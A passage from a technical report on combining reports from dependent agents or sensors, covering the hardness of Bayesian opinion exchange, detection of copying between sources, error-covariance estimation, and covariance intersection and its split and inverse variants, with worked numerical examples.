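These figures still assume that each sender uses only one source. If ten senders can each use any combination of three known sources, there are 2³⁰ possibilities, or about a billion.

Even partial knowledge of which senders could share a source can greatly reduce the computation. Suppose provenance records show that 20 senders work in four separate teams of five, and that only members of the same team could share a source. Each team can be grouped by shared source in 52 ways, which makes 52⁴, or about 7 million, combinations. If the teams' groupings are independent given what the receiver knows, it can handle the teams one at a time for each possible state, and needs only 4 × 52 = 208 calculations per state.

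### Agents that learn from one another's conclusions

Pooling can be hard even when the original evidence is independent and every agent knows the whole network. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) studied agents trying to learn which of two states is true. Each agent starts with a private signal that is independent of the others given the state. In every round, the agents tell their neighbours what they now believe and then update by Bayes' rule. They reveal only which state they think more likely in one version, and their exact probabilities in the other.

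The first exchange is easy, since each agent adds up its neighbours' log-likelihoods. After that, the neighbours' beliefs depend on what they have heard from others. Hazła and colleagues proved that working out the correct belief is then NP-hard in both versions. A fast method that worked in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

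Hazła and colleagues' proof for agents that reveal only the likelier state uses a two-layer network. Agents in the first layer have private yes/no signals. Each agent in the second layer watches two of them and announces "yes" if at least one has a "yes" signal. A final agent watches only the second layer, hears "yes" from everyone, and must work out which sets of first-layer signals could have produced those answers. Deciding whether "yes" signals for a fairly small set of first-layer agents could have done so is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard. Hazła and colleagues chose the signal probabilities so that the final agent should be almost certain of one state if "yes" signals for 85% of the first-layer agents could explain the answers, and almost certain of the other if every possible explanation requires at least 99.9%.

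A rough answer is no easier to find than an exact one, because the agent must solve the hard problem even to know which state to favour.

The same four researchers strengthened the result for agents that reveal only the likelier state. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win when two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. For agents that reveal exact probabilities, the paper proves that computing a belief exactly can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. That proof does not cover approximate beliefs, but the NP-hardness result does.

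Both papers are about the worst case. The 2017 proof relies on specially built networks and on combinations of signals whose probability shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Hazła and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard in typical cases. Their general method lists every combination of private signals and eliminates those that conflict with what the agent has heard. This is manageable for small groups. For yes/no signals, it takes on the order of 200 million steps with 10 agents and 9 × 10¹⁴ with 20.

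Some network layouts keep the computation easy at any size. If every agent also watches everyone its neighbours watch, no evidence reaches an agent only second-hand, and the bound for 20 agents falls to about 6,400 steps. Agents that reveal exact probabilities can also pool efficiently on a tree. When two neighbours have heard from the same agent and the receiver can't see that agent, the receiver may be unable to subtract the duplicate, as with agent D in the earlier example. A direct link to the hidden agent solves this.

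A builder who controls the messages can avoid the puzzle in any layout by having agents pass on each observer's running total, as described earlier, instead of their own conclusions. The messages are longer than a one-bit announcement of the more likely state, but the receiver only has to add.

Agents with Gaussian measurements can pool efficiently even if they exchange only conclusions. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) model agents who each make an independent measurement of a fixed quantity and tell their neighbours their current estimate in every round. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the original measurements. The weights depend only on the network, so an agent can calculate everyone's weights before anyone takes a measurement. An agent can't do this when the announcements are yes or no, because each announcement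 depends on which side of a threshold the sender's evidence falls.

In each round, the calculation inverts one matrix per agent, each at most N by N for N agents. For 200 agents, that takes roughly 1.6 billion operations per round. After at most 2ND rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents, every agent reaches the estimate it would have made with direct access to all the measurements. If the network is a tree, this takes only D rounds.

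Loops cause no problems here, although they made the channel filter fail, because each agent knows the layout of the whole network and remembers everything it has heard. The same calculation can handle known shared errors, since their covariances go into the matrices that the agents already invert. But Mossel and colleagues assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding errors could become serious as the agents' estimates converge, because the matrices become nearly singular.

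## Finding out which senders depend on one another

To pool dependent reports correctly, a receiver has to know which senders share an error and how large that error is. Often it has only the reports, and Bara proved that these are not enough. Suppose the state is equally likely to be yes or no, and two senders who are each right 70% of the time both report "yes". If one copied the other, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If they are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.845. The receiver sees the same two reports in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in both cases. Choosing the answer at random does not help.

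A receiver that thinks copying is as likely as not can apply Bayes' rule, which gives 0.753. That belief is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it is too high if the report was copied and too low if it was independent. The gap between the two cases widens with more reports. Ten yeses warrant a belief of 0.70 if nine are copies and 0.9998 if all ten are independent.

A longer record can show which senders depend on one another only if the receiver knows how accurate they are, even though exact copies never disagree. Two independent senders who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. So do two senders who are right 70% of the time if one copies the other on 57% of questions and answers independently on the rest. Each combination of answers is as common from one pair as from the other, so the receiver can't distinguish the pairs, however many reports it has. Yet when both senders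 report "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.74 for the second.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*. Two identical predictions may come from one camera image processed twice or from two separate images, and no rule that uses only the predictions can distinguish the two cases. The receiver needs other information, such as past outcomes, known error rates or a record of where the reports came from.

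### Grouping reports that read alike

Some systems treat reports with similar wording as duplicates instead of finding out whether the senders depend on one another. Bara tested this with 200 invented companies. Four software agents estimated each company's revenue, either all from one document or each from a different one. Bara then replaced the agents' explanations of their estimates with template text, worded either similarly or differently across the four. A program grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

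Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one document to four raised it by only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. A perfect program would have found three more groups with four documents than with one, and wording would have had no effect. Adjusting the program's similarity threshold did not solve the problem, because at every threshold the rate of wrongly merging reports from different documents or the rate of wrongly splitting reports from the same one was at least 85%.

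The test is deliberately harsh, because the explanations came from templates that took nothing from the documents. In ordinary use, agents that read the same document may well repeat its phrases, and similar wording would then be some evidence of a common source. The experiment shows that rewording alone can cause such a program to make errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Past errors, once outcomes are known

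When the true state becomes known, the receiver can subtract it from each report and look at the errors directly. Let eᵢ(t) be sender i's error on day t. If errors average zero, the estimated covariance of senders i and j after T days is

Cᵢⱼ = [eᵢ(1)eⱼ(1) + … + eᵢ(T)eⱼ(T)] / T

Dividing the covariance of two senders' errors by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation. The receiver needs both senders' errors from the same days. Graf warns that if a team records only separate statistics for each robot, no later analysis can recover the correlation.

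Graf gives an example in which two robots' errors can be strongly correlated even though their separate statistics make the robots seem to complement each other. One robot's position errors have variance 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south, while the other's have variances of 1 and 9, so each is at its worst in a different direction. If their east–west errors have a covariance of 1.8, the correlation between those errors is 1.8/(2 × 1), or 0.9.

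Estimated correlations are noisy. Suppose 20 senders have equal precision and every pair has the same error correlation, which the receiver estimates at 0.3 from 45 outcomes. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4. The pooled reports are as precise as 4.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and as 2.3 if it is 0.4, so the receiver knows the pooled precision only to within a factor of almost two. With only one pair of senders, it would need about 320 outcomes to get an interval this narrow.

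A receiver that estimates all 190 correlations separately does much worse. The table assumes Gaussian errors and no prior. It gives each variance as a multiple of the lowest variance a receiver could achieve if it knew the true covariance matrix.

| Past outcomes for 20 senders | Variance the receiver states | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 4.80 |
| 45 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
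| 400 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

With 45 outcomes, the receiver claims to be three times as precise as it is, because its weights exploit chance patterns in the record. If the senders all have the same precision and the same correlation, a plain average would have achieved 1.00. With fewer than 20 outcomes, the receiver cannot invert the estimated matrix. Graf recommends shrinking the estimates towards a simpler pattern and reporting intervals for the correlations. A cautious receiver can also use the upper end of the interval. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the receiver assumes 0.4, it overstates the variance of the pooled reports by only 28%.

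The outcomes also have to be accurate. Suppose 20 independent senders each have error variance 2, and the receiver checks them against a reference measurement whose error has variance 0.5. The reference's error enters every residual, so the senders' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The receiver would then treat the 20 reports as equivalent to 4.2 independent ones.

Checking reports against their own average is a worse way to detect dependence. If all pairs of senders have the same correlation, subtracting the average removes the shared error. With 20 senders, the residuals will have a pairwise correlation of about −0.05 whether the true correlation is 0 or 0.9.

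A builder who can't wait for outcomes can write test questions with known answers. Bara did this with 100 invented companies. The errors in the documents alone would have given any two agents' reports a correlation of 0.33. The agents also misread documents in similar ways, which raised the correlation to about 0.81 by his estimates. He estimated this shared tendency again on 300 more companies and got a similar result. But those companies came from the same kind of task, and agents that misread revenue figures in similar ways might not do so with medical records.

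Past errors are no use when a question must be answered before any outcomes are known, and they may be little help in finding rare faults. If fog disables every sender's camera on one day in a hundred, 45 days of records have a 64% chance of including no foggy day.

### What shared mistakes reveal

When senders choose among many possible answers, shared wrong answers are stronger evidence of dependence than shared right ones. Two pupils who both give the correct capital of Australia may each know it, but if both write the same obscure wrong town, one has probably copied.

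Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a calculation. Each question has one true answer and n equally likely false ones. A sender answering independently is wrong with probability ε, and a copier copies each answer with probability c. For two senders, the probabilities are:

| What two senders do on one question | If independent | If one copies the other |
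|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| Give the same false answer | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |
| Give different answers | D | (1 − c)D |

D is one minus the sum of the two probabilities above it. Dividing the last column by the middle one gives the factor by which each event multiplies the odds of copying. With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100, a shared true answer multiplies the odds by 1.2, a shared false answer multiplies them by 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

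Suppose the prior probability of copying is 20%, and two senders give the same answer to ten of twelve questions. If all ten shared answers are right, the probability of copying falls to 6%. If one of the ten is wrong, it rises to 95%, and if two are wrong, it rises to 99.99%.

Shared mistakes on yes/no questions are much weaker evidence of copying because there is only one way to be wrong. Each one multiplies the odds of copying by just 4.2, and the pair with two shared mistakes would have a 43% probability of copying. Popular mistakes are also weak evidence, because senders can easily make the same one independently. If half of all wrong answers are the same outdated one, sharing it multiplies the odds by about 8. A receiver should still account for popular mistakes when pooling, because a misconception that many senders hold is a shared error even if nobody copied.

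Exact matches between numerical reports can also reveal copying. If two independent river readers each have an error variance of 1 and report to the nearest millimetre, they will give the same number only about once in 350 times. Asking for more digits therefore makes verbatim copies easier to spot. Extra digits do not expose a sender that rereads the same gauge, because its reading error differs each time.

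The calculation needs the true answers, which the receiver may be trying to find. Dong and colleagues' program therefore alternates between the two problems. It estimates who copies, discounts the likely copies, votes on the answers, and uses the winning answers to re-estimate who copies. In their example, five sources list where five researchers work. Two sources copied a third, with some changes, and a simple majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. The program at first assigns an 87% probability of dependence to the other two sources, which are independent but share three answers. After the first vote selects those three answers as true, the program lowers this probability to 18%, while the probabilities for the copiers stay at 97% or more. It then gets four of the five researchers right, and gets all five right when it also weights sources by accuracy.

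The program has to allow for copying starting in the first round. Otherwise, copied reports can win the first vote, and their shared mistakes then look like shared truths. The ten-sender example earlier in the report failed in this way.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the resulting lists for 100 books against the covers. Majority voting got 71% right, weighting shops by accuracy 79%, allowing for copying 83%, and doing both 87%. Nobody knew which shops had copied, so the study shows only that the inferred links helped find the right answers.

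The search for copiers must compare every pair of sources. On the bookshop data, majority voting took 0.2 seconds and the full method took about three minutes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that copy detection can make truth finding ten to a hundred times slower. The slowdown matters little with 20 agents, because there are only 190 pairs to compare.

The method needs many questions that both senders answer, and enough mistakes to compare. If two senders are always right, the probability of copying rises from 20% to 95% only after they agree on 24 questions in a row. The receiver may already have acted on some shared mistakes by the time it has seen enough of them to detect a copier. A sender that wants to hide its copying can also alter some of the answers it copies.

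### Comparing a shared cause with separate causes

The calculation for copying is a special case of model comparison. An active inference agent can compare any two structures by calculating how probable each makes the reports, averaged over the hidden variables. This probability is called the model evidence, and free energy equals its negative logarithm when minimised exactly.

Take the four river readers again. In the shared-cause model, they read one gauge whose slip has variance 1. In the separate-cause model, each reads a different gauge with its own slip of variance 1. Every report has error variance 2 in both models, so the models differ only in how the reports vary together. If r̄ is the average of the four reports and S is the sum of their squared distances from it, then

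log evidence for shared cause − log evidence for separate causes = 0.84 + 0.11r̄² − 0.25S

Reports of 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.0 favour a shared gauge by about 3 to 1, because four separate gauges would rarely agree so closely. Reports of 0, 1, 2.6 and 3.6 have the same average but favour separate gauges by about 2 to 1. If the readers share a gauge, the agent needs about nine days on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, or about five if it also learns the true river level every evening.

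The agent can choose between the models without knowing any outcomes because the builder has told it how much the river varies and how accurate the readers are, so this doesn't contradict Bara's theorem. If instead the river's variance were 2, the gauge never slipped and each reader's error variance were 1, the reports would follow exactly the same distribution as in the shared-cause model. Given four reports averaging 1.8, the agent would then estimate the river at 1.6 with a variance of 0.22, whereas the shared-cause model gives 0.8 with a variance of 0.56. The agent can't tell from the reports which model is right, however many days of them it collects.

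An agent that can give instructions can test for dependence by sending one reader to a different gauge, which may have slipped by a different amount, and tracking the difference between that reader's report and the average of the other three.

| Situation | Variance of the gap before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| All four shared a slipping gauge | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Each already had a slipping gauge | 2.67 | 2.67 |
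| The gauges never slip | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The river level cancels out of the gap, so the agent doesn't need to know the level or how much it varies. But it needs about 20 days of reports before and after the move to be fairly sure that a change in variance isn't due to chance.

A poorly chosen prior can also make the comparison fail. If the builder expects the slip to have a variance of 100 when it is really 1, the shared-cause model spreads its probability over huge slips that never occur. Even with known outcomes, the separate-cause model's log evidence would then be higher by an average of 1.1 nats a day, although the gauge is shared. The builder can avoid this by estimating the variance from past errors. The agent must also compute the evidence from a joint belief about the river and the slip, because factorising that belief can reverse the result, as shown earlier.

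With many senders, the agent cannot compare all possible groupings, but it can compare two models for each pair, one in which the two senders are independent and one in which they are not. It should start with a low prior probability of dependence, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag nine or ten of 190 independent pairs.

### What provenance records can establish

A provenance record can help from the first report, before the receiver has any outcomes or a history of mistakes. If the record shows that an agent produced its report only by processing reports the receiver already has, Bara shows that the new report should leave the receiver's posterior unchanged. This holds only if the agent's language model added nothing from memory.

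Jin and colleagues built a system for robots that share a workspace with people. The system groups outputs by the camera images they came from. For each possible action, it takes the lowest amount of evidence that any output in a group gives, then adds these amounts across groups. When the researchers ran it on recorded data and supplied each output between one and eight times, none of its 720 decisions changed. Duplicating a number cannot change the minimum, so the test confirms that the system ignores copies but not that the grouping was correct.

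The grouping depends on what the records list as a source. The system puts any two reports that share a source in the same group, so a chain of shared sources can join reports that have none in common. For example, if one report uses a gauge, another a satellite and a third both, all three end up in one group. If every agent ran on the same language model and listed it as a source, the whole network would become a single group.

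A grouping can improve forecasting scores and still be wrong. In four of twelve tests on a handwriting dataset, Jin and colleagues found that wrongly counting repeated outputs as separate improved two standard scores for probability forecasts. It also made the system worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

Distinct evidence roots do not prove independence. Bara's examples are two datasets that sample the same population, two sensors that are affected by the same environmental noise, and two documents that rely on a third which nobody recorded. Jin and colleagues say their own groups are "not certificates of statistical or sensor independence".

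Records also do not show how strong a dependence is, so they work best together with past errors. Suppose the records divide 20 senders into four teams, each with its own source. The receiver can then use past errors to estimate two correlations instead of 190, one for senders in the same team and one for senders in different teams. The second correlation is a check on the records, because it should be close to zero if the teams are independent.

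Agents must record provenance when they produce a report, since it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The record must also be truthful.

### When dependence changes over time

Senders can start copying, stop, or move to a new source. Suppose 20 agents run on different models and have independent errors for 90 days. Then they all switch to the same model, and their error correlation becomes 0.5. Ten days later, the average correlation over the whole record is 0.05. A receiver using that average would count the 20 reports as 10.3 independent reports, when they are now equivalent to only 1.9.

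If the receiver uses only the last ten days and assumes one correlation for all pairs, its 95% interval for that correlation will run from about 0.26 to 0.74. The interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the old figure no longer holds. The receiver would learn very little about a single pair of senders from ten days of data.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, treat the copying relationship between two sources as a hidden state that can change. The sources may be independent, or one may be a copier that is either copying at that moment or idle. An idle copier behaves like an independent source, but the model distinguishes the two because an idle copier is more likely to copy at the next opportunity. By default, they assume a 99% probability that an independent pair or a copier stays as it is from one observation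 to the next. An active inference agent could include the same hidden state in its generative model.

The order and timing of updates provide evidence of copying that a single set of answers lacks. A source that often makes the same changes as another, but later, may be copying it, or may just be slow to notice changes. The model therefore allows for how quickly each source usually updates. Dong and colleagues collected weekly data on Manhattan restaurants from twelve websites. One site added restaurants after they had closed, which the researchers took as a sign that it had copied old listings.

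They also simulated sources whose copying they controlled. Detection from a single snapshot was poor. The F-measure, a score between 0 and 1 that is lowered by missed copiers and false alarms, was 0.25 or less. With 20 observations over time, the model identified more than 95% of copiers unless the sources captured few of the changes in the world. Its estimate of when an independent source started copying was off by 0.4 observations on average, and its estimate of when a copier became independent was off by 2. These estimates used observations from after the change, which a receiver would not have if it had to decide on the day.

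A provenance record can reveal a change sooner. If agents list the model they run on, the receiver learns of a model switch from the first reports after it. The receiver still doesn't know the new correlation, but it can stop relying on the old estimate and assume a high correlation until new outcomes arrive.

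## Pooling when the dependence stays unknown

A receiver may have no provenance records, past outcomes or shared mistakes from which to estimate the dependence between reports. It then can't work out the correct belief, but it can choose one that doesn't overstate its confidence, whatever the dependence is. The standard method for this conservative pooling is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised in the 1990s.

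### Dividing one unit of weight

Suppose two reports, r₁ and r₂, have precisions π₁ and π₂. The independence rule adds the precisions. Covariance intersection first multiplies one by a weight w between 0 and 1 and the other by 1 − w:

π = wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₂

pooled mean = [wπ₁r₁ + (1 − w)π₂r₂] / π

With more reports, each has its own weight, and the weights still sum to one. In several dimensions the precisions are matrices, but the formulas are the same.

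If the second report is a copy of the first, then r₁ = r₂ and π₁ = π₂, so the pooled mean and precision are the same as for the first report alone. This holds for any w and any number of copies. Covariance intersection also stops the runaway confidence in the triangle of agents A, B and C, where C's precision reached 85 on evidence that justified only 7. All three agents instead settle at C's original precision of 4. An agent can still add its own new observations in full if their errors are independent of what it has already heard.

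The receiver chooses w to minimize the pooled variance. For a single quantity such as the river level, π is an average of π₁ and π₂, so the variance is smallest when all the weight goes to the more precise report. If the two reports are equally precise, every w gives the same π, but equal weights are sensible because averaging reduces any errors the reports don't share.

In several dimensions, a mixture can be better than either report. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives two common measures of the size of a covariance matrix, its trace (the sum of the variances) and the logarithm of its determinant. For Graf's two robots, each most uncertain in a different direction, minimising the trace gives the first robot a weight of 0.57, and minimising the determinant gives it 0.60.

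| Position estimate | East–west variance | North–south variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot alone | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Second robot alone | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Covariance intersection, smallest sum | 1.75 | 1.61 | 3.37 |
| Independence rule | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |

The receiver should set w from the stated variances, before it looks at what the reports claim. If it gave more weight to whichever report it liked better, the guarantee below would no longer hold.

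### Why the stated variance is never too low

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two reports and e the error of the pooled mean. Multiplying the formula for the mean by π gives

πe = w(π₁e₁) + (1 − w)(π₂e₂)

Since e₁ has variance 1/π₁, the quantity π₁e₁ has variance π₁, and likewise π₂e₂ has variance π₂. For any two random quantities u and v,

var[wu + (1 − w)v] = w·var(u) + (1 − w)·var(v) − w(1 − w)·var(u − v)

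The last term never increases the total, because a variance cannot be negative. The variance of πe is therefore at most wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₂, which is π. Dividing by π² shows that the variance of e is at most 1/π, the variance the receiver states. The correlation between the reports affects only var(u − v), so it changes how much the receiver overstates its variance but never makes the stated variance too low. The argument does not require Gaussian errors.

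*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) describes a geometric version of the argument, which gives the method its name. An ellipse can represent each estimate's uncertainty. Whatever the correlation, the ellipse of the best possible pooled estimate lies inside the intersection of the two original ellipses, and covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains this intersection.

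The guarantee holds only if each report's actual variance is no larger than its stated variance. A sender that claims a variance of 0.1 when the true figure is 2 breaks the guarantee and also gets most of the weight. When every input meets this condition, the pooled report does too, so another agent can safely pool it again. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) calls this preserving conservativeness, and proves that, for two estimates, no other unbiased linear rule with this property gives a smaller covariance, even if each estimate covers only part of the hidden state.

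A receiver can get a smaller total error variance if it accepts a weaker guarantee. In the robot example, it could take the east–west position from the second robot and the north–south position from the first. Each coordinate then has an error variance of 1 under any correlation, and the sum is 2 instead of 3.37. But if the two errors are perfectly correlated, the variance along one diagonal is 2, while a receiver that treated the coordinates as unrelated would state 1. Covariance intersection avoids this problem because its bound holds in every direction. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) develops an alternative that is optimal for a worst-case correlation, and gives an example with partial measurements in which covariance intersection's bound is very conservative.

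### What the caution costs

If two reports of variance 1 are independent, the correct pooled variance is 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1. With ten independent reports, the correct variance is 0.1, and covariance intersection still gives 1. Graf describes this gap as the precision lost by not knowing the correlation, and as the reason measuring it is worthwhile.

The pooled estimate may be much better than the receiver thinks. With equal weights, the ten reports give a plain average, whose actual variance is 0.1. The receiver loses accuracy when it combines that average with other information. If its prior also has variance 1, it weights the prior and the average equally. Its mean squared error is then 0.28, when it could have been 0.09.

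For the four river reports, each with an error variance of 2, the pooled precision is 0.5. The receiver's prior is independent of the reports' errors, so the receiver adds the prior's precision of 1 in full. The receiver then states a variance of 0.67, which is correct if all four reports are copies.

### The logarithmic opinion pool

Covariance intersection is a special case of the logarithmic opinion pool, which multiplies whole probability distributions after raising each to a power:

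p(x) ∝ p₁(x)ʷ · p₂(x)¹⁻ʷ

Raising a Gaussian to the power w multiplies its precision by w, so for Gaussian beliefs this product gives the two formulas above. The simulated scientists in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* pool their beliefs this way. If the powers were all 1 instead of summing to 1, the product would give the independence rule.

For a yes/no state, the pool averages the senders' log-odds. If four senders each put the probability of "yes" at 80%, the pooled belief is also 80%. The independence rule, starting from even odds, would give 99.6%.

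The logarithmic pool guarantees a log score at least as high as the weighted average of the senders' scores, however much they copy one another. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a belief gives to the true state. Before scaling, the pool gives each state x the product p₁(x)ʷ · p₂(x)¹⁻ʷ, whose logarithm at the true state is that weighted average. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the matching arithmetic mean, so these products add up to at most one over all states. Scaling them to sum to one therefore never lowers the probability of the true state.

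An individual pooled belief can still be overconfident. Suppose the four senders are each right 80% of the time. When the true answer is "yes", they might take turns being wrong, so that all four say "yes" on only 20% of occasions. When it is "no", they might always be wrong together, so that all four also say "yes" on 20% of occasions. Four yeses are then equally likely in both cases and should leave the receiver at even odds, but the pool gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Such a pattern would be strange, but a receiver that knows nothing about the dependence can't rule it out. The guarantee for covariance intersection also holds only on average, because a variance describes errors over many occasions.

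### Separating out the independent part

A receiver rarely knows nothing at all about how errors arise. It may know, for example, that people who read a gauge make their own small reading errors, even if it has no idea which of them share a gauge. Split covariance intersection uses this knowledge. It divides each report's error variance into a part s, which may correlate with other reports to any degree, and an independent part v. With wᵢ as sender i's share of the single unit of weight, the report adds a precision of

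1/(s/wᵢ + v)

The rule inflates only the part whose correlation is unknown. If v is zero, the formula reduces to wᵢ/s, which is ordinary covariance intersection. If s is zero, it gives the independence rule.

In the river example, s and v are both 1 and each of the four readers gets a weight of 1/4. Each report adds 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, so together they add 0.8, the same precision the receiver would have calculated if it had known that all four used the same slipped gauge. A fully shared slip is the worst case for equally precise readers, so protecting against every case loses no precision when the slip is fully shared.

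The table shows the actual mean squared error of each rule, with the prior included.

| How the four reports are related | Best possible | Independence rule (states 0.33) | Split rule (states 0.56) | Covariance intersection (states 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gauges | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| One slipped gauge | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Copies of one report | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

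In the last row, the split rule is overconfident because copies have no independent part. A builder who uses the rule needs to know that each sender took its own reading. If the senders all run on the same language model, most of their reading error belongs in s.

An upper limit on the correlation leads to the same rule. According to Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, limiting the correlation between two reports to ρ amounts to putting a fraction ρ of each variance in the unknown part and the rest in the independent part. For the 20 senders whose correlation had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.4, a limit of 0.4 makes their reports worth 2.3 independent ones, whereas ordinary covariance intersection would count them as one.

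Cros and colleagues extend the split rule to errors whose correlation is known. One such error is the overnight change that all of yesterday's river readings miss, which a builder can describe exactly if they know how variable the river is. The original split rule has to put this error in the unknown part, but the extended rule keeps it separate, which gave tighter bounds in a two-dimensional example. Cros and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for two estimates. When the known correlation comes from a common noise, the computation grows in proportion to the number of senders instead of its cube.

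### Common information and common noise

Inverse covariance intersection is for two estimates that contain some of the same information and are otherwise independent. If the receiver knew the overlap, it could subtract it, as the channel filter does. Since it doesn't, it subtracts a bound on the overlap. With P₁ and P₂ as the two covariance matrices, the pooled precision is

P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − [wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂]⁻¹

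For a single quantity, the overlap could be as large as the smaller of the two precisions. Subtracting it from their sum leaves the larger precision, so the rule gains nothing over covariance intersection. With the two robots, the rule reduces the sum of the variances from 3.37 to 2.26, because the first robot has little information about the east–west position and the second has little about the north–south position, which limits how much information they can share.

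But this rule is hard to use in a network. Ajgl and Straka (2024) warn in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that the guarantee can fail if the stated covariances are larger than the true ones, if agents reuse estimates, or if the hidden state changes over time. Agents that pool conservatively produce covariances that are too large, which can invalidate the guarantee for the next agent that pools their reports.

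Ajgl and Straka also studied the mirror-image assumption, that two estimates contain a common noise of unknown size plus independent noises, as when people read a slipped gauge and nobody knows how much it slips. They found the result disappointing because the best guaranteed covariance is no better than with covariance intersection. In the river example, if the slip can have any variance, it might account for all of each report's error variance of 2, and the reports would then be no more informative than copies of one report. The assumption tightens the bound for some suboptimal weights, and unlike inverse covariance intersection, it still works when the stated covariances are too large.

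So besides knowing that reports share a source, the receiver needs some information about how much of their error the source explains, such as the size of the private part in the split rule.

### Combining partial knowledge from several senders

Sometimes each agent knows something about a different group of errors. *Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026) gives the example of vehicles that help one another estimate their positions. Each vehicle has its own position estimate and gets two more by receiving its two neighbours' estimates and measuring its position relative to them. The errors are correlated because the vehicles have exchanged estimates before. Each vehicle keeps an upper bound on the joint error covariance of itself and its neighbours, and sends this bound with its estimate. The receiving vehicle therefore has several bounds that cover some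 of the same errors.

Older methods would use only each neighbour's own error variance. The new method chooses the weights that minimise an upper limit on the worst case across all covariances that satisfy every bound. The bounds must cover all the uncertain errors that enter the estimates, or the worst case has no limit. Pedroso and colleagues find the weights with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation fast enough for real-time use. Their companion paper, *A Unified Family-optimal Solution to Covariance Intersection Problems with Semidefinite Programming* (2026), solves the ordinary, split and overlapping versions in one framework.

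Suppose three river readers each have an error variance of 2. Records show that B's errors are independent of A's and of C's, but nobody knows how A's and C's errors are related. Ordinary covariance intersection ignores these records and gives a total precision of 0.5. But even in the worst case, where C copied A, the receiver has two independent reports. The receiver can therefore count B's full precision of 0.5 and another 0.5 for A and C together, for a total of 1. If all three were independent, the total would be 1.5.

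### Choosing an action

Often a receiver needs to make a decision and has no use for a variance. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021, earlier circulated as *Robust Merging of Information*), De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed average payoff when the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related.

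In their example, a health agency must decide which patients should receive a new treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. The treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, and not treating is worth 0. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients have a cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. No study has looked at both symptoms together.

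Treating everyone with a cough has an average payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), or 8.5. Treating everyone without a fever has an average payoff of 6.5. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough.

| Rule | Payoff if symptoms are independent | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if there is a cough | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
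| Treat unless there is a fever and no cough | 8.75 | 7.5 | 10 |

With the second rule, the agency would gain 0.25 if the symptoms are independent but risks losing 1 if they are not. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, no rule guarantees a higher average payoff than using only the best source. A rule's payoff depends only on how often it treats Covid patients and how often it treats flu patients. Under the least favourable correlation, combining sources achieves only pairs of frequencies that the agency could also get by picking one source at random for each patient. Picking at random can't have a higher average payoff than always using the best source.

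This is like covariance intersection for a single quantity, which gives all the weight to the most precise report. With more actions, several sources can be useful, as they were for the two robots. Suppose there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed. Using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 15, but using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. With two states, the agency never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one, but with three or more states, it may need several sources even to choose between two actions.

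De Oliveira and colleagues also show that the range of possible correlations stays the same even if all the dependence is known to come from a common origin. If the agency knows how the sources within certain separate groups are related, it can treat each group as one source. Their paper leaves open the case where the groups overlap, as they do for the vehicles.

### When caution is worth its price

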